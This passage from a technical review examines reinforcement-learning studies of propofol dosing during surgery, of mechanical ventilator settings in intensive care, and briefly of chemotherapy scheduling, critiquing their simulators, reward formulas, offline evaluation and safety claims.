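Researchers first trained propofol controllers on patients simulated with pharmacological equations. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* counts six early studies of reinforcement learning for propofol. Their controllers adjusted the dose according to the bispectral index (BIS), which a monitor computes from electrical activity at the scalp. BIS ranges from 0 (no detectable brain activity) to 100 (normal wakefulness), and the usual range for general anaesthesia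 is 40 to 60.

Moore and colleagues tested this approach in human volunteers. They used Q-learning to train a controller on a single simulated patient, a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kg. Every five seconds the controller chose one of 15 infusion rates and lost points in proportion to the gap between BIS and its target. Training took 50 million simulated episodes, each of which varied the rate at which propofol passes from blood to brain by up to 25%. After a check on 1,000 simulated patients who varied more widely, the controller ran the pump for 15 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 26. None had surgery, so they received a painful electrical stimulus to the thigh in place of surgical stimulation.

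With a target of 60, BIS stayed within five points of the target for an average of 84% of the time, above the researchers' goal of 80%. The results were worse at the deeper target of 40. Moore and colleagues say that the controller narrowly missed the goal there, but their table of individual results averages 64%, and only two of the 15 volunteers reached 80%. (The lowest figure, 28%, came from a volunteer with a cold who had bouts of coughing.)

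In most sessions at the target of 40, the model's equations predicted a BIS markedly different from the measured one, too high for some volunteers and too low for others. The controller could still function because it responded to the measured BIS, not the prediction. Even with this feedback, noise in the signal and the delay in the drug's effect made the control oscillate in earlier pilot tests on volunteers, and the researchers had to change how the controller processed its inputs.

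There are good reasons to distrust population-average models. *Model Free Control Drug Dosing* points out that people with heart, lung, liver or kidney disease handle drugs differently from healthy volunteers. *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* calls all the models used in current automatic infusion pumps imperfect, and adds that drug distribution and metabolism can change considerably within one patient over a short time.

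In the simulator that Moore and colleagues used, for example, the curve relating propofol concentration to BIS came from 18 young, healthy volunteers, and even they varied more than the simulated patient did. The rate at which propofol moves from blood to brain ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 per minute in the volunteers, but only from about 0.13 to 0.21 in training. In the simulator, even that narrower range changes the lowest BIS after the same dose from 76.5 to 54.4, the difference between sedation and surgical anaesthesia.

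Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to solve this by training a small neural network on many simulated patients aged 18 to 90 and weighing 50 to 100 kg. Its typical error on 1,000 simulated test patients was 1.7%, compared with 3.4% for a conventional controller, which adjusts the infusion according to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

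The comparison somewhat favours the network because it had trained on the same ranges from which the test patients were drawn. The researchers had tuned the conventional controller by a rule of thumb on one generic patient, and they acknowledge that better tuning might have helped it. The blood-to-brain rate again varied only from 0.128 to 0.213. Schamberg and colleagues write that the ideal test would be a closely monitored clinical trial. They suggest animal studies, or a trial in which the program only makes recommendations, as reasonable ways to evaluate it.

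### Learning from 1,293 operations

Hospital records offer an alternative to the equations because they show how actual surgical patients responded. Cai and colleagues believed they were the first to apply offline reinforcement learning to real clinical anaesthesia. They collected records of 6,303 neurosurgical operations at West China Hospital and excluded those that lasted less than half an hour, lacked dosing information, had large gaps in the vital signs or used an inhaled anaesthetic instead of propofol. This left 1,293 operations, about a fifth of the total, with 284,281 records taken one minute apart. The researchers filled the remaining gaps with values from similar records.

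The 19 inputs to the policy, Policy Constraint Q-Learning, do not include heart rate, depth of anaesthesia, drugs that raise blood pressure or the amount of propofol already given. Leaving out earlier propofol matters because the drug takes time to act. Two patients may have the same blood pressure now, even though one received a large dose a minute ago and is about to become much more deeply anaesthetised.

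The method starts from CQL and adds a constraint on the policy itself, using two networks trained on the records. The first predicts the next state from the current state and a dose. The second infers from two successive states which dose the anaesthetist gave between them. When the policy proposes a dose, the first network predicts the resulting state, and the second infers a dose from the current state and that prediction. If the inferred dose is close to the proposed one, the proposal counts as plausible.

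Suppose anaesthetists ran the pump at 0.3 to 0.4 of its maximum in some state, and the policy proposes 0.9. The second network was trained only on ordinary doses for that state, so it might infer 0.4, and the gap of 0.5 would count against the proposal. Cai and colleagues thought comparing the doses directly would be too strict and might rule out better treatments. Their final version compares the networks' internal representations instead, which constrains the policy less.

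This constraint works only if the second network reconstructs unfamiliar doses inaccurately. But the training objective trains the two networks to recover the original dose as accurately as possible. If they learn to do this for doses outside the records too, the second network will return the proposed 0.9 as 0.9, and the dose will pass the check. A direct test would be to feed the networks extreme doses and count how many the constraint catches.

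Cai and colleagues compared their policy with several others. The returns in the table come from fitted Q-evaluation, and the dose error is the average percentage difference from the anaesthetist's dose.

| Policy | Predicted return | Dose error |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists | 59.1 | – |
| Soft actor-critic (no protection against extrapolation error) | 43.3 | 78.6% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 64.9 | 20.5% |
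| CQL | 66.6 | 8.9% |
| TD3+BC | 66.7 | 9.8% |
| Mildly conservative Q-learning (a relaxed form of CQL) | 69.0 | 12.2% |
| Policy Constraint Q-Learning | 73.1 | 7.9% |

The unconstrained learner did badly on both measures, so some constraint is clearly necessary. How much the new constraint contributes is less certain. It reduced the dose error by only one percentage point compared with CQL, and the two figures have standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.4 points. The difference in predicted return is larger than its standard deviations, but its value as evidence depends on whether the reward is sensible.

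### A target from the future

The target pressure is the patient's average over the whole operation, so the policy's inputs contain information about the future. If a patient is going to bleed heavily in the third hour, the target is lower from the start.

In actual use, someone would have to supply a different target, perhaps the patient's usual pressure before surgery. That might work well, but the retrospective results don't test it. They also keep the target fixed at the average pressure under the anaesthetist's treatment. A policy that gave different doses would change the pressures and therefore their average, so it isn't clear which target to judge it against.

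An average is also a poor standard of safety, because the reward then measures how steady the pressure is rather than whether it is safe. A patient whose mean pressure stayed at 50 mmHg throughout would earn the full +1 every minute, although most anaesthetists would regard that as dangerously low.

The reward also does not measure unconsciousness. Cai and colleagues chose blood pressure because it is easy to obtain and indicates the patient's general condition. This choice has some merit, since pressure often rises when a patient responds to surgery, and BIS has its own problems with noise and interference. But a patient can be awake with normal blood pressure, especially when other drugs are controlling it, and the policy would still receive the full reward.

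Propofol is also only one influence on blood pressure. If pressure falls because of bleeding, an anaesthetist can give fluid or a drug that constricts the blood vessels, but this policy can only change the propofol dose. Reducing the dose may raise the pressure a little, at the risk of waking the patient.

The same problem affects the finding that the policy used less propofol than the anaesthetists, an average of 3.72 mg/kg/h compared with 3.92. Cai and colleagues say that a lower dose would be clinically meaningful if it kept the depth of anaesthesia within the target range. The policy's inputs and reward include no measure of that depth, so the result could equally mean that some patients would have been too lightly anaesthetised. The difference is also small. The researchers say that two experienced anaesthetists may differ by 1 mg/kg/h in the same operation.

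### A dose penalty that points the wrong way

Cai and colleagues wanted the reward's drug penalty to save propofol only when blood pressure was near the target, and not to hold the policy back when it was far away. The formula in their preprint is

$$R_{\text{dosage}} = -\frac{|\text{MAP} - \text{MAP}^*|}{\text{MAP}^*}\,a$$

where MAP is mean arterial pressure, MAP\* is the target and $a$ is the infusion rate as a fraction of the maximum. With a target of 80, a pressure of 104 and a rate of 0.5, the penalty is $-0.30 \times 0.5 = -0.15$. When the pressure is exactly on target, the penalty is zero at any rate. The formula therefore discourages propofol most when pressure is far from the target, which is the reverse of the stated aim.

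When blood pressure is too low, the penalty favours giving less propofol, which is sensible because a lower dose usually raises the pressure. The penalty also favours giving less when pressure is too high, even though the patient may be responding to the surgery and need more.

The formula may be a misprint. Replacing the relative distance with 1 minus that distance would give the behaviour that Cai and colleagues describe, and the code may do so. If the code instead follows the printed formula, the penalty cannot exceed 0.15 while pressure is within 15% of the target, so it probably had little influence on the learned doses. With the corrected formula, running the pump at half its maximum when pressure is on target would incur a penalty of 0.5, half the reward for perfect pressure. A lower average dose would then be a fairly direct result of the reward.

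### Close to the anaesthetist, yet better

Cai and colleagues calculate the dose error by treating the anaesthetist's dose as the best one, and they present the policy's closeness to that dose as a sign of safety. But they also predict that the policy will earn 24% more reward than the anaesthetists, which is possible only if the anaesthetists' doses are not always the best. In that case, some of the 7.9% "error" must be improvement, and closeness cannot show which part is improvement and which is harm.

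The estimated 24% gain in reward is more likely to come from fitted Q-evaluation overestimating what the policy would achieve than from small, well-timed changes to doses that are already good. A difference of 7.9% of the average dose is only about 0.3 mg/kg/h, less than a third of the difference that the researchers expect between two experienced anaesthetists, and it would be surprising if such small changes raised the reward that much. They could still do so, because the reward jumps by half a point or more at fixed distances from the target, so a small change in pressure can sometimes matter a lot.

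Rare, dangerous mistakes can also have little effect on an average. Recommending ten times the anaesthetist's dose in one minute out of every thousand would add only 0.9 percentage points to the average dose error. Cai and colleagues report that their method produced fewer outliers than the other methods, which is encouraging. They also cap the dose, but at the largest dose anywhere in the dataset, which could be far too much for a frail patient.

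The test was also easier than real use because, at each minute, the policy received the state produced by the anaesthetist's earlier doses rather than its own. Its mistakes therefore could not build up over the operation. It is also unclear whether the five-fold cross-validation kept all minutes from an operation in the same fold. If minutes from one operation appeared in both the training and test data, the policy could have learned that patient's usual dose from the neighbouring minutes, and the measured dose error would be too low.

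The researchers also cite as evidence that the policy's doses correlated more strongly with blood pressure than the anaesthetists' did (0.245 compared with 0.081). They attribute this partly to anaesthetists having several patients and limited attention. However, the policy's reward depends mainly on blood pressure, while an anaesthetist also considers the stage of surgery and other signs, so the anaesthetists' weaker correlation may reflect better information. The researchers' other evidence is an analysis of which inputs most affected the policy's doses. Sufentanil came first, followed by features such as sex, age and weight, and only then current blood pressure.

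Cai and colleagues also report confidence intervals, which covered most of the anaesthetists' doses. They made these by drawing 100 random doses around each recommendation, so the intervals show how widely the policy's doses vary, but not how uncertain a dose's effect on the patient is. Any interval will also cover most doses if it is wide enough.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that data from a single hospital cannot show how the policy would perform elsewhere. They also write that nobody has yet established how well their retrospective scores match performance on patients, and that this should be done before any controlled clinical use.

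### Controlling two drugs at once

Anaesthetists adjust propofol and an opioid together, and each strengthens the effect of the other. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control*, trained policies to control propofol and remifentanil every 30 seconds. They used 550 general and 459 thoracic operations from VitalDB, a public database of surgical recordings from Seoul. Each drug has its own action value, and the researchers tried seven ways of combining the two into a value for the pair. The simplest adds them:

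$$Q_{\text{total}} = Q_{\text{propofol}} + Q_{\text{remifentanil}}$$

This makes learning easier but limits what the policy can represent. Suppose a patient does well with a high dose of either drug and a low dose of the other, but badly if both are high or both are low. A sum of separate values can't represent this, because the best propofol dose in a sum never depends on the remifentanil dose. Even so, the simple sum had the highest reward of any method in general surgery.

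The reward depends only on BIS. It is 1 at a BIS of 50, about 0.88 at 40 or 60, and about 0.61 at 30 or 70. Because this reward tracks unconsciousness, it avoids the main weakness of the one Cai and colleagues used. But blood pressure, heart rate and breathing no longer affect the reward, although the policy receives all three as inputs.

Li and colleagues trained one set of policies by trial and error on simulated patients and another on the records alone, then compared both with what anaesthetists had done. Every policy achieved a higher reward than the anaesthetists, and the best one exceeded theirs by 16% in general surgery and 9% in thoracic surgery.

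There is reason to doubt that these gains would appear in patients. The anaesthetists' scores come from recordings of real operations, while the policies' scores come from simulated patients. The target BIS of 50 also favours the policies. The anaesthetists' average error in general surgery was 0.206, which, if read as a fraction of the target, puts BIS about 10 points from 50, near the edge of the normal range. They may have been content with any value in that range, so much of the gain may come from the policies aiming for 50 when the anaesthetists were not.

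The simulator is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees trained on the recorded operations. It explained about 90% of the variation in BIS, but only when predicting 30 seconds ahead, and errors can accumulate over hours of simulated surgery. A random forest also cannot predict values outside the range in its training data, so the simulated patient's BIS and blood pressure will never fall below the lowest recorded values, however large an overdose the policy gives. The simulator is therefore unreliable for overdoses, which a safety test should examine.

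A forgiving simulator may also explain why the policies trained on records did so well. They used the ordinary maximum over doses, with no penalty for unfamiliar ones. In the neurosurgical data, the unconstrained learner had a much lower predicted return than the anaesthetists, so one would expect similar trouble here, which the simulator could have hidden.

*How is remifentanil dosed without dedicated indicator?* (2025) also notes that VitalDB gives the total amount of drugs injected as single doses, but not when they were injected. The study therefore excluded patients who had received such injections of propofol, ephedrine and several other drugs that affect consciousness or circulation. This and its other criteria left 290 of 6,389 patients. Li and colleagues instead filtered their operations by the timing and length of the recordings. If an ephedrine injection with no recorded time raised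 a patient's blood pressure, their simulator could have attributed the rise to whatever the propofol pump was doing at the time.

The best method also changed with the type of surgery. Among the policies trained on records, the one that ranked first in thoracic surgery ranked last in general surgery. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers must choose the method carefully for each clinical setting, but without a trial on patients, researchers can choose only by the simulator's scores.

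Other recent work has similar limits. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists a 2025 propofol controller by Zhang and Wang that kept BIS between 40 and 60 for longer than a conventional controller, again in simulation. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* describes a policy that can recommend infusion rates for propofol and ketamine, another anaesthetic, or leave the decision to the clinician. The policy's feedback signal is the predicted course of four markers of inflammation, which also respond to the burn and to any infection. The study used only existing records from two intensive-care databases. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) also concerns patients outside the operating theatre, who may be sedated for days.

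## Ventilator settings: policies learned from intensive-care records

A mechanical ventilator pushes air and oxygen into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Intensive-care staff manage it over days, whereas an anaesthetist adjusts propofol from minute to minute. A poor ventilator setting can do damage that appears only later. Public databases record the settings and whether each patient survived, which makes ventilation an obvious subject for offline reinforcement learning.

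### How a ventilator injures the lungs it supports

*Tidal volume* is the amount of air in one breath. Doctors scale it to ideal body weight, calculated from sex and height, because lungs don't grow when a person gains weight. A man 175 cm tall has an ideal weight of about 71 kg, so a breath of 6 mL/kg is roughly 420 mL. *Positive end-expiratory pressure* (PEEP) is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs after the patient breathes out, which helps stop the tiny air sacs from collapsing. The *inspired oxygen fraction* runs from 21%, as in room air, to 100%.

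*Driving pressure* is the pressure in the lungs at the end of inhalation, minus PEEP. Stiff lungs need a higher driving pressure to take in the same volume. Doctors set the tidal volume in volume-controlled ventilation and the pressure in pressure-controlled ventilation, and the other quantity depends on the patient's lungs.

Large breaths and high pressures overstretch lung tissue. Too little PEEP injures air sacs by letting them collapse and reopen at every breath. Too much oxygen is toxic. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) summarises the usual limits. Patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, should start with breaths of about 6 mL/kg and a driving pressure of no more than about 15 cmH₂O. Other patients should receive breaths of less than 8 mL/kg. But *Ensuring Safety in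 Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 37% to 42% of patients received lung-protective ventilation.

The quickest ways to raise a patient's blood oxygen, larger breaths and more oxygen in each breath, can also injure the lungs. Smaller breaths are gentler but remove less carbon dioxide. Higher PEEP can reopen collapsed parts of the lung but overstretch healthy parts, and it can lower blood pressure by reducing blood flow back to the heart. The right compromise differs between patients and can change within hours for the same patient.

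### VentAI and very small breaths

Peine and colleagues built an early policy, VentAI, from 11,943 periods of volume-controlled ventilation in MIMIC-III. Every four hours, for up to 72 hours, it picks one of seven ranges for each of tidal volume, PEEP and oxygen fraction, giving $7^3 = 343$ combinations. They grouped patients' conditions into 650 clusters and applied ordinary Q-learning, with a reward of +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

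VentAI scored 83.3 by weighted importance sampling on MIMIC-III and 84.1 on a second database, eICU, which covers 208 American hospitals. The clinicians scored 51.1, but that figure comes from a learned model and looks too low. Peine and colleagues also report that their best policy, which scored 91.98 on test data, beat the clinicians' observed results by 20.9. If that is a difference in points, as their other comparisons are, the clinicians scored about 71. Their patients' 90-day mortality of 15.8% supports a similar figure, since it gives an average reward of 68.4 before discounting. If the clinicians did score about 71, VentAI's lead shrinks from 32 points to about 12.

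Some of the remaining gain may reflect outdated practice in the data. The clinicians in MIMIC-III used an average tidal volume of 8.3 mL/kg, well above what guidelines now advise, and Peine and colleagues expect a smaller gain on recent data. They stress that VentAI chose 5 to 7.5 mL/kg three times as often as the clinicians did and never went above 15 mL/kg.

Their tables also show that VentAI chose breaths of 2.5 to 5 mL/kg 2,406 more times than the clinicians did, an increase of 5,119%. The clinicians therefore chose them about 47 times in 36,225 decisions, and VentAI about 2,450 times. The training set was three times as large as the test set, so it probably held about 140 decisions in which clinicians chose such breaths, spread over 650 clusters. This is very little evidence for a treatment that the policy recommends at one decision in fifteen. Very small breaths are not necessarily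 wrong, but a trial of about 3 mL/kg that Peine and colleagues cite combined them with a device that removes carbon dioxide directly from the blood.

The paper illustrates VentAI with two men who died. Over 72 hours, VentAI would have changed their settings 23 and 25 times, whereas the clinicians changed them 16 and 5 times. VentAI's returns are given as +96 and +98, which amounts to near-certain survival. One of the men had end-stage kidney disease, and nobody can establish from records that different ventilator settings would have saved him.

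### DeepVent

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2023) keeps VentAI's 343 combinations of settings and its four-hour steps over the first 72 hours of ventilation. It also uses MIMIC-III, with 80% of the patients' courses for training and 20% for validation. Its policy, DeepVent, uses a neural network instead of clusters, and CQL with a penalty weight of 0.1 instead of ordinary Q-learning.

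DeepVent's inputs are demographic details, vital signs, laboratory values and fluids. They do not include the breathing rate, the current ventilator settings or any pressure in the lungs, so the policy has no direct measure of how stiff the lungs are. Kondrup and colleagues kept variables with up to 95% of their values missing. For those with more than 30% missing, they carried the last measurement forward for a limited time, or used an average if there was no earlier measurement.

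The final reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. Because one reward at the end makes learning difficult, Kondrup and colleagues added a smaller one at each earlier step, based on APACHE II, a standard score of how ill an intensive-care patient is. They removed oxygen fraction and breathing rate from the score, so as not to favour "normal" ventilator settings in patients who need unusual ones. With $A_t$ as the modified score, the intermediate reward is

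$$\frac{A_{t+1} - A_t}{\max_A - \min_A}$$

A higher APACHE II score means a sicker patient, so the formula printed in the DeepVent paper rewards deterioration. Yu and colleagues, who adapted this reward for their own policy, subtract in the opposite order. The printed formula is probably a misprint, but the sign matters a great deal because of the discount factor.

Kondrup and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.75$ after trying several discount factors. At the first of 18 decisions, survival then adds less than 0.01 to the discounted return, since $0.75^{17} \approx 0.0075$. A change in APACHE II equal to 5% of its range over the next four hours shifts the return by 0.05. DeepVent is supposed to promote 90-day survival, but its early choices therefore depend much more on short-term changes in the score.

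The researchers evaluated the policies by FQE, using only the survival reward:

| Policy | Average value at the start of ventilation |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.502 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.572 |
| CQL with the survival reward only | 0.729 |
| DeepVent | 0.743 |

These values are far too high for a discount factor of 0.75 over 18 decisions, so the evaluation almost certainly used a factor closer to 1. If so, it gave later rewards more weight than DeepVent's training did.

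The physicians' value also comes directly from recorded outcomes, while the other three are FQE estimates. Behavioural cloning only imitates the physicians, yet its estimated value is 0.07 higher than theirs, nearly 30% of DeepVent's lead. Imitation may improve on the physicians somewhat by ignoring individual doctors' odd choices, but the gap could equally mean that FQE overestimates value. Leaving discounting aside, a rise from 0.502 to 0.743 would cut mortality from about 25% to 13%, an extraordinary effect for three ventilator settings over three days.

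Kondrup and colleagues then compared DeepVent with a double deep Q-network, which has no penalty for unfamiliar treatments. They classed patients as unusual if at least one measurement at the start of ventilation was in the top or bottom 1%, and about a quarter of patients qualified. The double deep Q-network's estimated value exceeded 1, the highest return possible, and the excess was larger for unusual patients. DeepVent's estimate stayed below 1 and was almost the same in both groups.

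The researchers take this as a sign of stability. But people with extreme measurements are often sicker, so a good estimate should probably be lower for them. Staying below 1 is also an easy test to pass, because it rules out only estimates better than certain survival.

### What a safe range can show

The main argument for DeepVent's safety is that its recommendations match ranges supported by clinical studies. Most of its tidal volumes were between 5 and 7.5 mL/kg, within the usual optimum of 4 to 8. Most of its PEEP recommendations were between 0 and 5 cmH₂O, and treatment commonly starts at 5. The network trained without the CQL penalty often recommended tidal volumes above 15 mL/kg, which doctors rarely use and which could seriously injure the lungs. This difference is useful evidence that the penalty prevents gross errors.

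But the ranges are loose enough to allow conflicting policies. VentAI, trained on the same database, was 27% less likely than the clinicians to choose PEEP below 5 cmH₂O, and Peine and colleagues cite trials supporting higher PEEP for moderate and severe ARDS. VentAI was also 60% less likely to choose oxygen concentrations above 55%, whereas many of DeepVent's recommendations exceeded that level. Both papers present their policy as consistent with good practice. Doctors disagree too. In the data of Yu and colleagues, intensivists in Aachen often set PEEP between 9 and 13 cmH₂O.

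A range also doesn't show which patient receives which setting. Suppose one patient needs a tidal volume of 5 mL/kg and another needs 8 mL/kg. A policy that swaps the two will produce the same distribution of tidal volumes as one that gets both right.

Even the recommended 6 mL/kg can be too much. Driving pressure is the tidal volume divided by the lungs' *compliance*, the volume they take in for each unit of pressure. For the man who receives 420 mL, a compliance of 50 mL/cmH₂O gives a driving pressure of 8.4 cmH₂O. If his lungs stiffen and compliance falls to 20, the same breath needs 21 cmH₂O, which is over the limit of 15. DeepVent has no pressure among its inputs, so it can distinguish these situations only through indirect signs.

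Settings that are acceptable individually can also be wrong in combination. DeepVent often recommends low PEEP and often recommends high oxygen. In a patient with severe ARDS, using both may leave much of the lung collapsed while exposing the rest to toxic levels of oxygen, which is why ARDS treatment protocols specify the two settings jointly. Kondrup and colleagues plot each setting separately, so readers cannot tell from their charts how often DeepVent recommends this combination.

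A safe setting can also become unsafe as the patient's condition changes. A PEEP of 10 cmH₂O may help a patient in the morning and harm the same patient in the afternoon, after bleeding has lowered the blood pressure. A policy that uses data grouped into four-hour blocks can miss this change, so it may recommend a harmful setting even though every setting it recommends is within range.

Kondrup and colleagues propose letting doctors accept or reject each of DeepVent's recommendations at first. They say this stage would carry practically no risk, and they expect full automation to follow. The evidence doesn't support such confidence. When Yu and colleagues later tested DeepVent on simulated patients, its settings met their safety limits less often than clinicians' settings did.

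### A policy that doctors can read

Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, tried to balance oxygen and lung protection explicitly. Their policy is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient's measurements that ends in a set of ventilator settings. They trained it on 10,739 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III. The reward is one point for each percentage point by which blood oxygen saturation rises, minus 0.375 points for a tidal volume of 10 mL/kg or more and 0.75 for an oxygen fraction of 60% or more.

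The reward counts a change in oxygen saturation only if saturation is below 95% both before and after the step. Lee and colleagues added this condition so that the policy would not be rewarded for pushing oxygen too high. But it also means that a fall from 96% to 80% is not penalised, while a recovery from 80% to 94% then adds 14 points, so this dangerous dip scores higher than a steady 96%.

Lee and colleagues tested their policies on simulated patients, using similar cases in the records to predict each patient's next state. A tree trained without the two penalties used 60% oxygen or more at 99% of steps, and every simulated patient finished at a saturation of 95% or above. With the penalties, a tree of the same size never used the aggressive settings, and 99.7% of patients still finished at 95% or above. Among the remaining 0.3%, saturation fell by an average of 1.87 points. The researchers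 conclude that the tree works badly for patients who need aggressive treatment.

That conclusion makes clinical sense, but it rests on very few patients. The test set contained about 2,150 periods of ventilation, so if the researchers simulated each one once, 0.3% is about six patients. CQL with the same penalties raised saturation by 0.63 points in its own low group, which on the same assumption was about three patients.

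The tree's clearest advantage is that a doctor can spot a strange rule in it that could go unnoticed in a neural network. One version divides patients mainly by the carbon dioxide in their arterial blood, with cut-offs at 19.5 and 92.1 mmHg (normal is about 40). A patient at 30, who may be breathing too much, therefore starts on the same branch as one at 80, who is breathing far too little. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians aim for very different levels.

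### Why dividing settings into bins affects safety

A ventilator accepts almost any value within its limits, but VentAI, DeepVent and the decision tree all choose from a list of ranges, or *bins*. Having a fixed list makes Q-learning much simpler. The trouble is that the number of combinations multiplies with every setting. Yu and colleagues use six levels of PEEP, eight of oxygen fraction, seven of breathing rate, five for the ratio of time spent breathing in and out, and eight of inspiratory pressure:

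$$6 \times 8 \times 7 \times 5 \times 8 = 13{,}440$$

The dataset covers 11,585 patients and 994,080 hours of ventilation. In two-hour steps, that gives about 497,000 decisions, an average of 37 for each combination of settings, spread across every kind of patient. Clinicians return to a few familiar combinations, so most of the others must have far fewer examples or none.

Wider bins improve coverage. Lee and colleagues used only 196 combinations, and 164 of them appeared in the records. But a wider bin specifies the setting less precisely. DeepVent's top bin for oxygen is "above 55%", which could mean 56% or 100%, and its bin for tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg runs from about 355 to 530 mL for a man with an ideal weight of 71 kg. Its lowest bin for PEEP includes both no PEEP and the usual starting value of 5 cmH₂O.

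Someone must therefore turn the bin back into a number, by a fixed rule or by judgement. The network's estimate of the bin's value is an average over the patients and settings in it. If nearly all those patients had a PEEP of 5, the average is very weak evidence about a PEEP of 1.

Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this conversion in *IntelliLung*. They started with a policy that gives exact values, sorted those values into bins, and converted each bin back to a number in four ways. A separate network, trained on the records, then scored how typical the resulting settings were for the patient's state, using an average log-likelihood (higher means more typical).

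| Setting given to the patient | Score |
|---|---|
| The policy's exact value | −0.38 |
| Most common value in the bin | −35.99 |
| Random value near the most common one | −262.21 |
| Average value in the bin | −618.84 |
| Random value from anywhere in the bin | −2,452.91 |

The last row most closely resembles a clinician who is given only a range and picks a number from it, although a clinician would choose more carefully. The scores probably exaggerate the medical danger. Doctors tend to set round numbers, so such a network scores a PEEP of 6.3 as very unusual even if its effect is almost the same as that of 6. But the conversion does damage the evaluation, because with every method except using the most common value, FQE greatly overestimated the policy's value or failed to converge.

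### IntelliLung

IntelliLung is a European project with 15 medical and technical partners to develop an advisory system for ventilation. Its policies choose the mode (volume-controlled or pressure-controlled) and set numerical values for breathing rate, tidal volume, driving pressure, PEEP and oxygen fraction.

Yousuf and colleagues used bins defined by clinicians, which gave 26,880 combinations of settings, but only 1,870 appeared in the records. Their binned policy can choose only from those 1,870, so it cannot select an unseen combination. The total seems to include an "off" option for tidal volume and for driving pressure, because the mode determines which of the two the doctor sets. If so, only 2,688 combinations are possible on a ventilator, and clinicians had used about 70% of them. The restriction then excludes fewer dangerous choices than it appears to. It also allows a combination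 for every patient even if clinicians used it only once.

This policy estimates the value of a combination by adding up a separate value for each setting, as the simplest method for propofol and remifentanil did. It has the same weakness, apart from the limits set by the permitted list. It cannot learn that a patient who takes smaller breaths usually needs more of them to clear the same amount of carbon dioxide.

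Yousuf and colleagues also adapted two methods to work without bins. In the first, implicit Q-learning, the network gives a probability for each mode and a bell curve for each numerical setting. The probability of the whole decision is the product of the two parts, so in logarithms

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \pi(a^{d} \mid s) + \log \pi(a^{c} \mid s)$$

where $a^d$ is the mode and $a^c$ the numerical settings. The second method, EDAC, trains several value networks and trusts a treatment less when they disagree about it.

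The reward is based on discussions with clinicians, who regard death as a poor measure of ventilation because it often results from the underlying disease. Each hour, one part of the reward gives the weighted share of seven measurements that are in a safe range. Blood acidity, carbon dioxide and three measures of oxygen have a weight of 2, while blood pressure and heart rate have a weight of 1. The reward also subtracts 1 for every hour on the ventilator and adds a bonus for ventilator-free days, the days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator within about a month.

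This is closer to what ventilation can achieve than a reward for survival alone, but it has some odd consequences. The upper limit for oxygen saturation is 96%. A patient who breathes little extra oxygen and has a saturation of 98%, with the other two oxygen measures equally high, loses half the hourly score, although nothing is wrong. None of the seven measurements records the strain on the lungs, so injury counts only if it later upsets one of them or prolongs ventilation. (Yu and colleagues put driving pressure in their reward for this reason.)

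The bonus can also be as large for a patient who dies as for one who survives. In a 30-day count, a patient who comes off the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 29 has 24 ventilator-free days, the same as a survivor who spent six days on it. Some definitions assign zero ventilator-free days to anyone who dies within the period. Yousuf and colleagues chose theirs to distinguish deaths on the ventilator from deaths after coming off it.

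They trained the policies on about 1.25 million hours of ventilation from 12,572 patients in MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Swiss database HiRID. Each patient's data went entirely into either the training set or the test set. The predicted returns come from a version of FQE, and the last column uses the bin test's measure of typicality.

| Policy | Predicted return | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
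| Implicit Q-learning, exact values | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL, bins | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC, exact values | −3.02 | −38.13 |

The further a policy departs from the records, the better it appears to perform. This could be because larger changes help patients or because FQE is less accurate where it has less data, and these results cannot show which. Yousuf and colleagues warn that FQE can overestimate performance in such cases. They favour implicit Q-learning, which has the smallest predicted gain, because clinicians are more likely to accept it.

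Their analysis also bears on the safe-range argument for DeepVent. Across all patients combined, the tidal volumes their policies chose closely resembled the clinicians'. But when the researchers accounted for each patient's state, typicality for tidal volume fell to −11.77 for implicit Q-learning and −167.77 for EDAC. Avoiding bins alone therefore did not keep EDAC close to clinical practice.

The IntelliLung project had begun recruiting patients at its lead site by August 2025, according to CORDIS's *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*. The registry entry in Decentrialz's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, updated in April 2026, lists the study as still recruiting, with a target of 530 patients at five sites. The study is observational and, according to Tundra Space's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care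 Unit*, mainly measures how well the staff's settings match the system's recommendations. A close match would suggest that the system follows current practice, including the habits it is meant to improve. If they differ, either the system or the staff could be wrong, and finding out which would take a trial that compares patients' outcomes.

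## Chemotherapy: from simulated patients to small hospital datasets

Chemotherapy drugs attack dividing cells, including healthy ones in the bone marrow, gut and hair follicles. Oncologists therefore give them in cycles, with a short treatment followed by a rest so that healthy tissue can recover. In advanced colon cancer a cycle often takes two weeks, so six months of treatment involves about 13 dosing decisions, whereas the propofol records of Cai and colleagues contain one for every minute of surgery.

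The effects of a dose also take much longer to appear. White blood cell counts may fall a week or two later, nerve damage from the drug oxaliplatin builds up over months, and survival may remain unknown for years. A policy has to learn from few decisions, and it is hard to tell which of them caused a good or bad result.

### Doses set by protocol

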